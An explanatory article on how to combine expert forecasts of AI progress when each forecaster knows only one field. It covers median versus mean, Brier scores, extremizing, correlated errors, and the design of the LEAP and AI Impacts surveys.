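# Combining expert forecasts of AI progress when no one follows every field

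## Why no single forecaster can follow all of AI

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date, or of when they will be able to do a certain thing. AI advances in many subjects at once, from mathematics to robotics, so people who commission forecasts usually ask a group and combine the answers into one, a step called pooling or aggregation. The methods range from plain surveys to betting markets, and all of them face the difficulty that no participant follows every field.

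Suppose someone asks a mathematician, a security researcher and a virologist in what year AI will match human experts in general. The mathematician has watched AI systems settle open problems in her subject, and she answers 2027. The security researcher sees models find software flaws faster than his colleagues can repair them, but he doesn't yet trust them to decide which repairs come first, so he says 2029. The virologist plans her experiments with a model every day, but a person still has to grow the cells, so she says 2040. Each is right about what they have seen, but none has seen the other two subjects up close or knows what the AI laboratories have found and not yet published.

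One way to combine forecasts of 2027, 2029 and 2040 is to take the median, or middle value, which is 2029. Another is to take the mean, the sum divided by the number of forecasts, which is 2032. If the virologist changes her forecast from 2040 to 2100, the median stays at 2029 but the mean rises to 2052. Survey organisers often report medians because one extreme forecast has little effect on them. But the median also discounts an outlier who knows something the others don't.

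### Fronts that move together

Each of the three follows one capability front, meaning an area of ability where AI progress can be tracked separately. A common driver, such as a new training method, can move several fronts in the same few months. If the fronts moved independently, it would be enough to ask one specialist about each front and combine the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines results from many tests into a single capability index. The index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without that training have gained about 6 points a year. However, an index of this kind can't show which fronts moved, which a virologist would want to know.

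A cross-field jump is a fast rise in AI ability in one field that comes from an advance made elsewhere, or that hits several fields at once. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test, 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. These scores don't show how much each field advanced with this release, but a forecaster who followed only one of the tests would have had no reason to connect a rise in its scores with rises in the other two.

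The three people in the example have some shared information, since they have all read the same launch announcements and tried the same chatbots. Private information is what only one or a few of them know. For example, only the virologist has seen a model recommend a step that would have killed her cell culture. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) built a theory of pooling forecasts on this distinction in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. In their theory, a forecast that used everyone's evidence would tend to be more extreme than a common kind of average.

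The laboratories hold the private information that matters most. One example is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Outsiders could not calculate how fast OpenAI's loss was falling until its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the figures. He admitted that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of where the company stands (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) then calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Two weeks after OpenAI's release, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded by publishing his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and remarked that "labs rarely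 share this kind of data".

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's loss curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. It also cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that people tend to overestimate the computing power behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a single training run. If he is right, many outsiders held the same false belief, and adding more of them to a pool of forecasters would not have corrected it.

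### Hayek's tin

The economist Friedrich Hayek described a version of this problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues against central economic planning. He criticized economists for treating the relevant facts as "given" to a single mind, when they exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge". For example, a shipper earns his living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. Nobody can send such knowledge to a planning board as statistics, because statisticians get their totals by lumping together things that differ in the ways that matter.

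Hayek's answer was the price system. If a new use for tin is found, or a source of tin disappears, the people close to the event react, the price rises, and users of tin all over the world economise. They don't need to know which of the two happened. Hayek argued that this works because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap", so the relevant information passes from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches everyone it affects.

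Much of Hayek's argument applies to forecasting AI. A virologist's knowledge of one bad protocol is much like a shipper's knowledge of half-empty steamers, and it will never show up in a benchmark average. Hayek did allow that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though the difficulty then becomes choosing them. Much of what bears on AI progress is scientific, so the case for an expert panel is stronger here than the case for a planning board was in the tin trade. But knowing which training run is going well this month is clearly knowledge of time and place.

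The comparison fails because errors in AI forecasts can take much longer to correct than errors in prices. Prices move every day, and a manufacturer who misjudges the supply of tin loses money within weeks. A question about when AI will match experts may stay open for decades, and in the meantime nothing forces a mistaken forecaster to change. Hayek himself granted that prices work less well as they become more rigid, and a forecast that nobody can check until 2050 is very rigid.

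The comparison between forecasts and prices also fails on causes, and this seems the more serious failure for jumps that cross fields. A buyer of tin can ignore why the price rose, because the price already reflects everything that affects him. A forecaster who hears that AI has leapt ahead in mathematics needs to know why. If the leap came from training on proofs that a computer can check, it may well spread to software exploits, since a computer can also check whether an attack works. It may hardly affect virology, where the check takes days in an incubator. If the leap came from a better base model, AI should improve in all three fields. A virologist therefore needs the mathematician to explain the cause of the leap as well as give a number.

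Some people who have relevant knowledge aren't allowed to act on it. Hayek's shipper profits openly from what he knows, but laboratory staff who do the same can lose their jobs. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes an employee whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly using internal knowledge to bet on prediction markets, where people trade on future events. Some of this knowledge may affect market prices anyway. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, 2025. They placed the bets in the week or so before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The timing is suspicious, but the bettors could also have been lucky.

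### Settling and scoring a forecast

Slow settlement matters because we can't tell who forecasts well until questions settle. A probability forecast is a number from 0% to 100% for how likely an event is. A 70% forecast allows that the event may not happen, but across many such forecasts, about seven in ten of the events should occur. If only four in ten do, the forecaster is overconfident.

Forecasters need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how a question comes out. "AI matches experts" can't be resolved without specifying which AI, which experts, at what cost, and who judges. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated since June 2025, tries to specify these. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system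 that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Somebody must still judge whether such a system exists, so the question resolves "yes" if more than half of the LEAP panelists agree before 2100 that it does. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

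A forecast of this kind also requires predicting what the judges will say. One question in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the generalists put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. The two groups may have disagreed about Bostrom as well as about AI.

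LEAP made an error on the same point. It gave panelists three scenarios and asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each as the best description of AI progress. The institute then reported the average answer for "rapid progress", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected that share of their colleagues to call it rapid. The blogger titotal explained this in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*.

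Once a question has settled, the usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose the security researcher gave an event 90% and the virologist gave it 60%. If it happens, he scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and she scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, he scores 0.81 and she scores 0.36. Anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

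The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30 if she says 100%. The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted this property because weather forecasters were hedging to suit the scoring systems of the day. His 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double today's. In its example, a forecaster scored 0.19 on ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

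That 30% is the base rate, how often events of this kind have happened, and a skilled forecaster has to do better than simply predicting it. For a first-of-its-kind event in AI, the base rate is often unclear. Questions that resolve soon are the best available substitute for Hayek's daily prices. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel had expected AI to take more than half a year to reach about that level. It learned within weeks that progress was faster than it had expected, but only in software.

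### Who the forecasters are

A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of a question's subject, so whether someone is a domain expert depends on the question. A virologist is a domain expert on whether AI will troubleshoot a failed cell culture but a layperson on whether it will prove a theorem. AI researchers are experts on how systems improve, but they are often laypeople on the skill a system is about to acquire. When LEAP launched, its expert groups were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, with no separate group of mathematicians or biologists.

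Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The idea goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about nearly everything that mattered (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). LEAP's working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), defines a superforecaster as someone who finished in the top 2% in a year of a tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, or who was a top performer on the public site Good Judgment Open. Superforecasters tend to know base rates and revise their forecasts in sensible steps. They rarely have private information about AI, and the tournaments in which they made their names were geopolitical, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress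 Forecasts*. Even so, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, with the next batch due to settle in 2030.

Laboratory staff know about unreleased models and failed training runs. About 20 of LEAP's roughly 340 experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the panel's median would barely reflect anything that only they knew. LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the public, who know how AI tools perform in ordinary jobs and households. That knowledge helps with questions about adoption but much less with questions about virology. AI systems now make forecasts too, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of them trailed ten professional forecasters by a margin that was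 not statistically significant.

### Three ways a pooled forecast can fail

A pool of forecasters can fail in three quite different ways, which call for different fixes. When a group misses a jump, just saying that the forecasters were bad doesn't much help anyone designing the next panel.

Sometimes experts collectively know enough to foresee an advance, but nobody combines what they know. For example, a training researcher might know that a new method works wherever a computer can check the answer, and a security researcher might know that a computer can check whether an exploit works. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they imply a jump in hacking ability. This implication goes unnoticed if the two researchers never meet, or if a survey keeps their forecasts but discards their reasons. A better forecasting procedure could fix this.

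Sometimes the group had the relevant knowledge but discounted it. One forecaster wrote down the reason, the others read it, and the group's final forecast hardly changed, perhaps because the claim came from a company with something to sell or because earlier claims like it had not held up. More discussion won't necessarily help in these cases, because the group needs some way to tell whose reasons deserve weight.

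Sometimes nobody who could be asked knows about a discovery that matters to the forecast. The discovery may not have been made yet, in which case no procedure can extract it. Or a laboratory may be keeping it confidential, in which case only publication would help.

It can be hard to tell whether forecasters lacked evidence or made too little of it. Although OpenAI's loss figures look like a clear case of knowledge that no outsider had, the forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that outsiders had enough evidence to expect a sudden jump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already described the company's model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and it was widely known that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. gw offers this explanation only as the hypothesis to beat, which seems the right amount of confidence, since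 gw had already seen the curve and it is easy to find an explanation that fits afterwards. A forecast made before the figures came out, using Brockman's remark to predict a faster fall in loss, would be much better evidence. It would also matter whether that forecaster had been right before, since on a panel of several hundred people someone will have predicted almost any outcome.

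## How partial forecasts are combined mathematically

The members of a panel may together hold enough evidence to foresee a jump in AI ability, yet their pooled forecast can miss it because of the formula used to combine their individual forecasts. The usual formulas, the mean and the median, always give an answer between the lowest forecast and the highest. But when people hold different pieces of evidence, the right answer can lie above all the forecasts or below all of them.

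### Adding up what each person saw

Suppose the mathematician, the security researcher and the virologist all forecast how many points a broad index of AI ability will rise next year. They have read the same launch announcements, which imply a rise of 10 points. Each also has private evidence. The mathematician's implies a further 6 points, the security researcher's 5 and the virologist's 1, so they forecast 16, 15 and 11. The mean is 14 and the median is 15, but someone with all the evidence would forecast 10 + 6 + 5 + 1 = 22.

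Anyone who knows that the shared evidence is worth 10 can recover 22 from the three forecasts. They add up to 42, and this sum counts the shared 10 three times, so subtracting it twice leaves 22. For n forecasters who share one body of evidence and otherwise know separate things, the rule is:

combined forecast = sum of the forecasts − (n − 1) × shared forecast

The mean falls short because it divides each person's private evidence by the number of people. The mathematician's private evidence is worth 6 points but raises the mean by only 2, and on a panel of 300 it would raise the mean by 0.02.

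The general version of this example is the partial information model, which comes from *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) states it simply. The quantity being forecast is a sum of independent pieces, each averaging zero before anyone looks. Each piece is visible to some group of experts, from a single expert to all of them. An expert's best forecast is the sum of the pieces they can see, because their best guess for every other piece is zero. Three experts can form seven such groups: each alone, each pair, and all three together. If the mathematician and the security researcher had also shared a piece that the virologist hadn't seen, subtracting 10 twice would still leave that piece counted twice.

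The model assumes that forecasters use their evidence correctly and differ only because they have seen or used different evidence. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a later paper on the model, contrasts this with an older approach, which assumes that everyone has the same information but makes individual mistakes in reading it. If 16, 15 and 11 are noisy readings of the same evidence, 14 is a good combined forecast and 22 is absurd. Forecasters on real panels surely differ for both reasons, and the three numbers alone aren't enough to tell how much each reason contributes.

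### Probabilities and odds

Many questions about AI call for a probability. Probabilities can't be combined by adding, but evidence can be combined by multiplying odds. Suppose a certain jump has a base rate of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Two specialists look into it separately and each says 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so each specialist's evidence has multiplied the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, someone who had both would multiply the original odds by 49/9 twice, which gives odds of 49 to 81. That is a probability of about 38%, almost four times what either specialist said.

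Here, two specialists' evidence is independent if, once you know whether the jump happens, knowing one specialist's evidence doesn't help you predict the other's. If both found the same leaked memo, for example, their evidence isn't independent.

Taking the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns the multiplication into addition, so the rule from the index example carries over. The combined log-odds equal the sum of the forecasts' log-odds minus n − 1 times the starting log-odds. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example with a base rate of 80% and two independent forecasts of about 89%. The right answer is about 94%. Without the subtraction, the result is 98.5%, because the sum counts the base rate twice.

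Most organisers average forecasts instead of adding them. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, while log-odds pooling averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. Both give 10% for the two specialists, but they can differ a lot when forecasters disagree. If three people say 1% and one says 50%, linear pooling gives 13%, log-odds pooling gives 3%, and the median is 1%.

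The best choice depends on why the three said 1%. If they had seen nothing relevant and gave the base rate, their forecasts contain no evidence, and the combined answer should be the fourth person's 50%. If they had seen the same evidence as the fourth person and read it differently, an answer well below 50% is reasonable. As a rough guide, Frongillo and colleagues say that linear pooling suits forecasters with redundant information and log-odds pooling suits those with independent sources.

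*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* uses a two-coin example to show that individual forecasts alone don't determine the right combined forecast. One coin is fair and the other has two heads. Someone picks one at random, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters both say 2/3, the combined probability is still 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched different flips of the coin.

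### Extremizing

Organisers who know that an average understates the group's evidence can correct for it by extremizing, which means moving the pooled forecast further from its starting point. The usual formula is:

extremized forecast = start + a × (average − start)

The factor a is greater than 1. The index example starts from the shared forecast of 10, and the average is 14, so a factor of 3 gives 10 + 3 × (14 − 10) = 22. For the two specialists, starting from 2% and applying a factor of 2 in log-odds gives the 38% above. When all the private evidence is independent, the right factor is the number of forecasters.

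Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, proved that this problem affects averages in general. They assume calibrated forecasters, meaning people whose forecasts match how things turn out on average. A calibrated forecaster with no evidence gives the base rate every time, and the more evidence a forecaster uses, the more their forecasts vary from one question to the next. A combined forecast that used everyone's evidence should therefore vary at least as much as the forecasts of the best-informed member. But a weighted average never varies more than its most variable member and usually varies less, so it stays too close to the base rate unless one member knows everything the others know and gets all the weight. The median has much the same defect.

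They also simulated five forecasters under two conditions. In one, the forecasters had no evidence in common and together held 80% of all there was to know. In the other, their evidence overlapped heavily and together they held only 32%. The table shows each method's average squared error on 10,000 new cases. Always giving the starting value would give an error of about 1.

| Method | No overlap | High overlap |
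|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Median | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Extremized weighted average | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Best possible use of the forecasts | 0.20 | 0.68 |

With no overlap in what the five simulated forecasters knew, extremizing removed most of the error, and the best factor was about 5, the number of forecasters. With high overlap, the best factor was about 1.3 and the gain was small. One forecaster knew only what all five shared. The best formula added the other four forecasts and subtracted three times that forecaster's forecast, which extremizing an average can't do.

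Both corrections need data. Satopää and Ungar chose the factor and the weights by fitting them to cases with known outcomes. The best possible formula requires knowing how much information each forecaster has and how much each pair's information overlaps, but it doesn't require outcomes. For a panel the size of LEAP's, with about 340 experts, that would mean estimating nearly 58,000 quantities.

A simpler version of the model treats all forecasters alike. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, each person holds a share δ of all the information, and any two people have a proportion λ of their information in common. The model converts each forecast to the probit scale, which measures distance from the middle of a bell curve, and multiplies the average by γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = n / ((n − 1)λ + 1) and n is the number of forecasters. Converting the result back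 to a probability gives the combined forecast. Suppose five people each hold a tenth of the information and each says 60%. If their information is identical, the combined forecast is 60%. If half of it overlaps, the forecast is 67%, and if none does, it is 96%. So extremizing by a fixed amount, without some idea of the overlap, is close to guesswork.

The paper also tested this version on 44 superforecasters and 123 real events, mostly geopolitical, of which 23 happened. The average probability had a Brier score of 0.132, the average log-odds 0.128, and the model 0.123. The improvement is modest, as one might expect, because superforecasters tend to know a lot and work in groups, so each has already used most of what the others know. The paper notes that a team's average often needs little or no extremizing.

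### Where to start from

The two-coin example and the superforecaster test both start from 50%. This is a common choice, and much of the practical literature describes extremizing as moving a forecast toward the nearer of 0% and 100%. Starting from 50% can be badly wrong for rare events. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the pooled forecast should be above 30%, but moving it toward the nearer extreme, 0%, would lower it.

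The same mistake is worse for a jump in AI ability. The two specialists each said 10% against a base rate of 2%, so both had found evidence that the jump was coming. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 2 squares the odds of 1 to 9 and gives 1 to 81, or about 1%. The combined forecast is below the base rate, even though both specialists' forecasts were above it.

An organiser might not notice the harm, because most rare events don't happen. Moving a forecast from 10% to 1% cuts the Brier score from 0.01 to almost zero when the event doesn't happen, and raises it from 0.81 to 0.98 when it does. The change improves the average score if fewer than about 6% of such events happen. If forecasters tend to overrate dramatic events, an organiser who tuned the formula on a long list of them would see the scores improve, even though the formula would fail on the few that mattered. For the same reason,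 the test on 123 events, 100 of which didn't happen, is weak evidence about how to pool forecasts of a jump.

Starting from the base rate is better, but for a jump of a new kind nobody can measure the base rate well, and the answer is very sensitive to it. With two independent forecasts of 10%:

| Starting probability | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 38% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% |

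A pooled forecast of 38% therefore assumes that the jump started at 2%, and anyone who reports the forecast should state that assumption. The panel's own forecast on the same question before the new evidence arrived is a reasonable starting point. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on a related correction, likewise suggests using the forecasters' common prior mean, which is what they would all have forecast without private evidence.

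### Why a larger panel doesn't cure a shared blind spot

So far each forecaster has used their evidence perfectly. Real forecasters also make errors, and averaging does reduce errors, provided they aren't all the same error. Suppose that each of n forecasts has an error with variance s² (the average squared error, if forecasts are right on average), and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The variance of the sum is n × s² for the individual errors, plus n(n − 1) × r × s² for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

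s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors of n forecasters each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is s²(r + (1 − r)/n). If r = 0, this is s²/n, so a panel of 100 has a hundredth of the variance of a single forecaster. If r = 0.5, the variance is 0.625s² with four forecasters and 0.505s² with 100, so adding 96 more people hardly helps. At that correlation, if one forecaster typically misses by 10 points, the average of four misses by about 7.9 and the average of 100 by about 7.1. However large the panel, its typical miss would stay above 7.07 points.

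*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. In the formula above, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r = 0.5, a panel of 100 is slightly less informative than two independent forecasters. Four people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 would do better, with a variance of 0.325s². An organiser with a budget for 100 forecasters should therefore focus much more on choosing people whose errors are less correlated than on finding another hundred.

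Errors in AI forecasts are likely to be correlated because most people outside the laboratories work from the same launch announcements and published charts. If nobody on the panel knows about a new training method, everyone's forecast will be too low by roughly what that method adds. This also applies to experts in different fields. A virologist and a mathematician know very different things, but a common cause of progress in both fields would surprise them in the same month and in the same direction. Asking both of them covers two subjects, but the second expert may add no independent information about the common cause.

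The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions, and errors from a blind spot may not. If every member is 8 points too low year after year, the average of any number of them will also be 8 points too low.

Extremizing makes a shared mistake worse. Suppose the base rate of a jump is 2%, and two specialists both say 1% because they read the same article, which wrongly claims that progress has stalled. Pooling their forecasts as though their evidence were independent counts the article twice and gives 0.5%, which is more extreme than either forecast. The pooled forecast of 38% calls for similar caution, because two specialists might both say 10% after hearing the same exciting rumour.

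### Pooling when nobody knows the overlap

Organisers usually receive only the forecasts and don't know what information each forecaster has seen. Some recent theoretical work studies how well a formula can combine forecasts without this knowledge, even in the worst case. The results are mostly useful for showing the limits of such formulas.

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) scored a pooling method by how much it reduces squared error compared with always giving the starting value, divided by the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve. A score of 1 means the method does as well as that person, and 0 means it does no better than the starting value. With no restriction on what the experts know, no method can guarantee a score above zero.

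They therefore assumed diminishing returns, meaning roughly that each extra expert's evidence is worth less once you have heard the others. (Their exact condition is stronger. It also requires that when one more expert's evidence becomes public, any group finds it easier, or at least no harder, to predict what any other group would conclude.) Under that condition the guaranteed scores are:

| Number of experts | Follow one at random | Average | Average, then extremize |
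|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The method in the last column requires knowing the starting value, and its factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. If only the forecasts are known, no method can do much better than a plain average. The guarantees shrink as the group grows because more people can hold more separate evidence, so a method that recovers only part of it misses more. These guarantees are for the worst case, and a typical panel may do better. Neyman and Roughgarden also explain why no single factor is right for every group. The best factor is 1 if the experts all saw the same evidence and equals the number of experts if they all saw different evidence, so the compromise is wrong in both cases. Their theorems cover quantities such as points on an index, and they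 didn't prove that the factor also works for the log-odds of a jump.

An example in Frongillo and colleagues shows how little of the experts' knowledge their forecasts can reveal. Each expert sees one private piece of evidence and one piece that everyone shares, all equally important, and the quantity to be forecast is the sum of all the pieces. Together the experts know the answer exactly, but the share of the squared error that any formula can remove using their forecasts shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. The best formula removes 75% with three experts and about 4% with 100. Adding up 100 forecasts counts the shared piece 100 times, so the extra 99 copies have to be subtracted. The forecasts don't show exactly how large that piece is, and a small error in estimating it is multiplied by 99. Asking one expert what they expect another to forecast would reveal the shared piece, and the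 answer could then be calculated exactly.

For probabilities, Chen and colleagues studied two experts whose evidence is independent in the sense described above, and an organiser who knows neither the base rate nor how closely the event depends on the condition the experts are trying to detect. They measured regret, the extra squared error compared with someone who knows everything about the set-up. Their method multiplies each expert's log-odds by 0.585 and adds the results. Its regret is never more than about 0.0255, while the regret of a plain average can reach 0.0625. They also proved that no method can guarantee less than 0.0234, so under these assumptions a better formula could lower the worst-case regret by only about 0.002.

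The method can be far off when forecasting a rare jump. Its two weights of 0.585 add up to 1.17, so it averages the log-odds and then moves the result slightly away from 50%. Two forecasts of 10% become about 7%, whereas with a base rate of 2% the answer should be 38%. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers the average error over everything the two experts might say. Two simultaneous warnings may be a small part of that average. If the evidence can be dependent in any way at all, Chen and colleagues find that no method guarantees a lower regret than ignoring the experts and always answering 50%.

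Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, showed that an organiser who sees repeated forecasts from the same experts can often learn the best formula for combining them, without knowing beforehand which evidence each expert sees. Their proof assumes that the experts start from the same prior and update it correctly, that each sees some subset of a set of independent signals, and that the pattern of overlap between those subsets stays the same. The last assumption might hold for a monthly question about software benchmarks, but not in a field where last year's best-informed person has since left the laboratory.

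Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, look for a combined forecaster who is calibrated and better informed than the original experts. In their example, three situations, A, B and C, are equally likely. One expert can't tell A from B, and says 30% in either and 70% in C. Another can't tell B from C, and says 10% in A and 60% in either B or C. Both are calibrated. Since the chance is 10% in A and the chances in A and B average 30%, the chance in B must be 50%. The combined forecaster can therefore say 10% in A, 50% in B and 70% in C. A plain average of the two experts' forecasts in B would be 45%.

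Combining forecasts this way also requires the organiser to know how common each situation is and what each expert tends to say in it, but not the true chances. Tang and Zhang have in mind a hospital, which might know this from years of case records. They found an efficient algorithm that works if the combined forecaster may sometimes choose its answer at random. If it must always give the same answer in the same situation, the problem is NP-hard even with two experts, so no known fast method works in every case. For AI jumps, the lack of records is the more serious obstacle, because the same specialists have not faced the same situation many times before.

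### Evidence that matters only in combination

The most worrying limit for forecasts of cross-field jumps is the assumption of diminishing returns. Neyman and Roughgarden show why they need it with an example in which two experts each see the result of a separate coin flip, and the event happens if exactly one coin lands heads. One coin's result doesn't help predict the event, so each expert forecasts 50% whatever they saw. The two results together determine the answer, but no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.

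Knowledge about AI can have this structure too, as when the training researcher and the security researcher each know one of two facts that together imply a jump in hacking ability. Suppose the jump will happen if and only if both facts are true, and each fact independently has a 10% chance of being true, so the initial forecast for the jump is 1%. Each researcher then learns that a different fact is true and raises their forecast to 10%. Averaging their forecasts gives 10%, and the rule for independent evidence, correctly starting from 1%, gives 55%, but someone who knew both facts would forecast 100%.

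The second fact helps more than the first here. By the squared-error measure above, either fact alone removes about a tenth of the uncertainty, and the other then removes the rest. The forecasters have made no mistake, and adding more people who know only one of the facts wouldn't help. The forecasters would have to tell each other what they know. If two people had instead read the same blog post, they might also both say 10%, and then 10% would be the right combined forecast.

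## Expert surveys: many specialists, one question

An expert survey puts the same questions to many people separately and publishes a summary of their answers. Respondents don't talk to each other, so a survey would miss the jump in hacking ability that the training researcher and the security researcher could foresee only by combining what they knew. How much else it misses depends on how the organisers choose respondents, word questions and combine answers.

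### From the invitation to the published date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to everyone it could contact who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 of them, about one in seven.

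Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes the precautions against a biased sample in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views on AI risk had little reason to answer more often than others. Women still answered at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people with a first degree from Asia at 84%. People with Asian degrees tend to expect human-level AI sooner, so the published dates are probably a little late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such samples may also contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

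The survey loses more expertise through its mailing list than through refusals. The list covers people who publish AI papers, so it leaves out virologists, as well as laboratory staff who published nothing that year because their employers keep their results confidential.

The 2023 survey asked when each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build such a system within a year if it chose to. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person only four tasks, which produced about 250 estimates per task. Suppose five of the 250 people who got the laundry question build robot hands and know of an advance that raises their estimate for 2028 by 40 points. If the other 245 haven't heard of it, the average rises by 0.8 points. Sending the question only to robotics researchers would produce fewer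 answers, but the average would reflect more of what those researchers know.

Each respondent gave three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. Half named the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being achieved. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that outperform people at every task, those who named years put the 50% chance 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the two wordings at random, so the wording probably explains the 17-year difference. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the headline date between 2022 and 2023. The format also doesn't ask for reasons, so a respondent who has seen something new can't tell the organisers what it was.

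To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues first fitted a full curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who had given an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But the combined result hardly changed when he used curves that matched every answer exactly.

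The choice of average matters much more. For each year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities, and the headline date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%, which may be a year that no respondent named. Adamczewski considered averaging the years instead, but a few enormous answers dominate that mean. When respondents named the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every job, the mean answer was about 784,000 years away and the median was 70 years away. He chose the median of the probabilities, though he had very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

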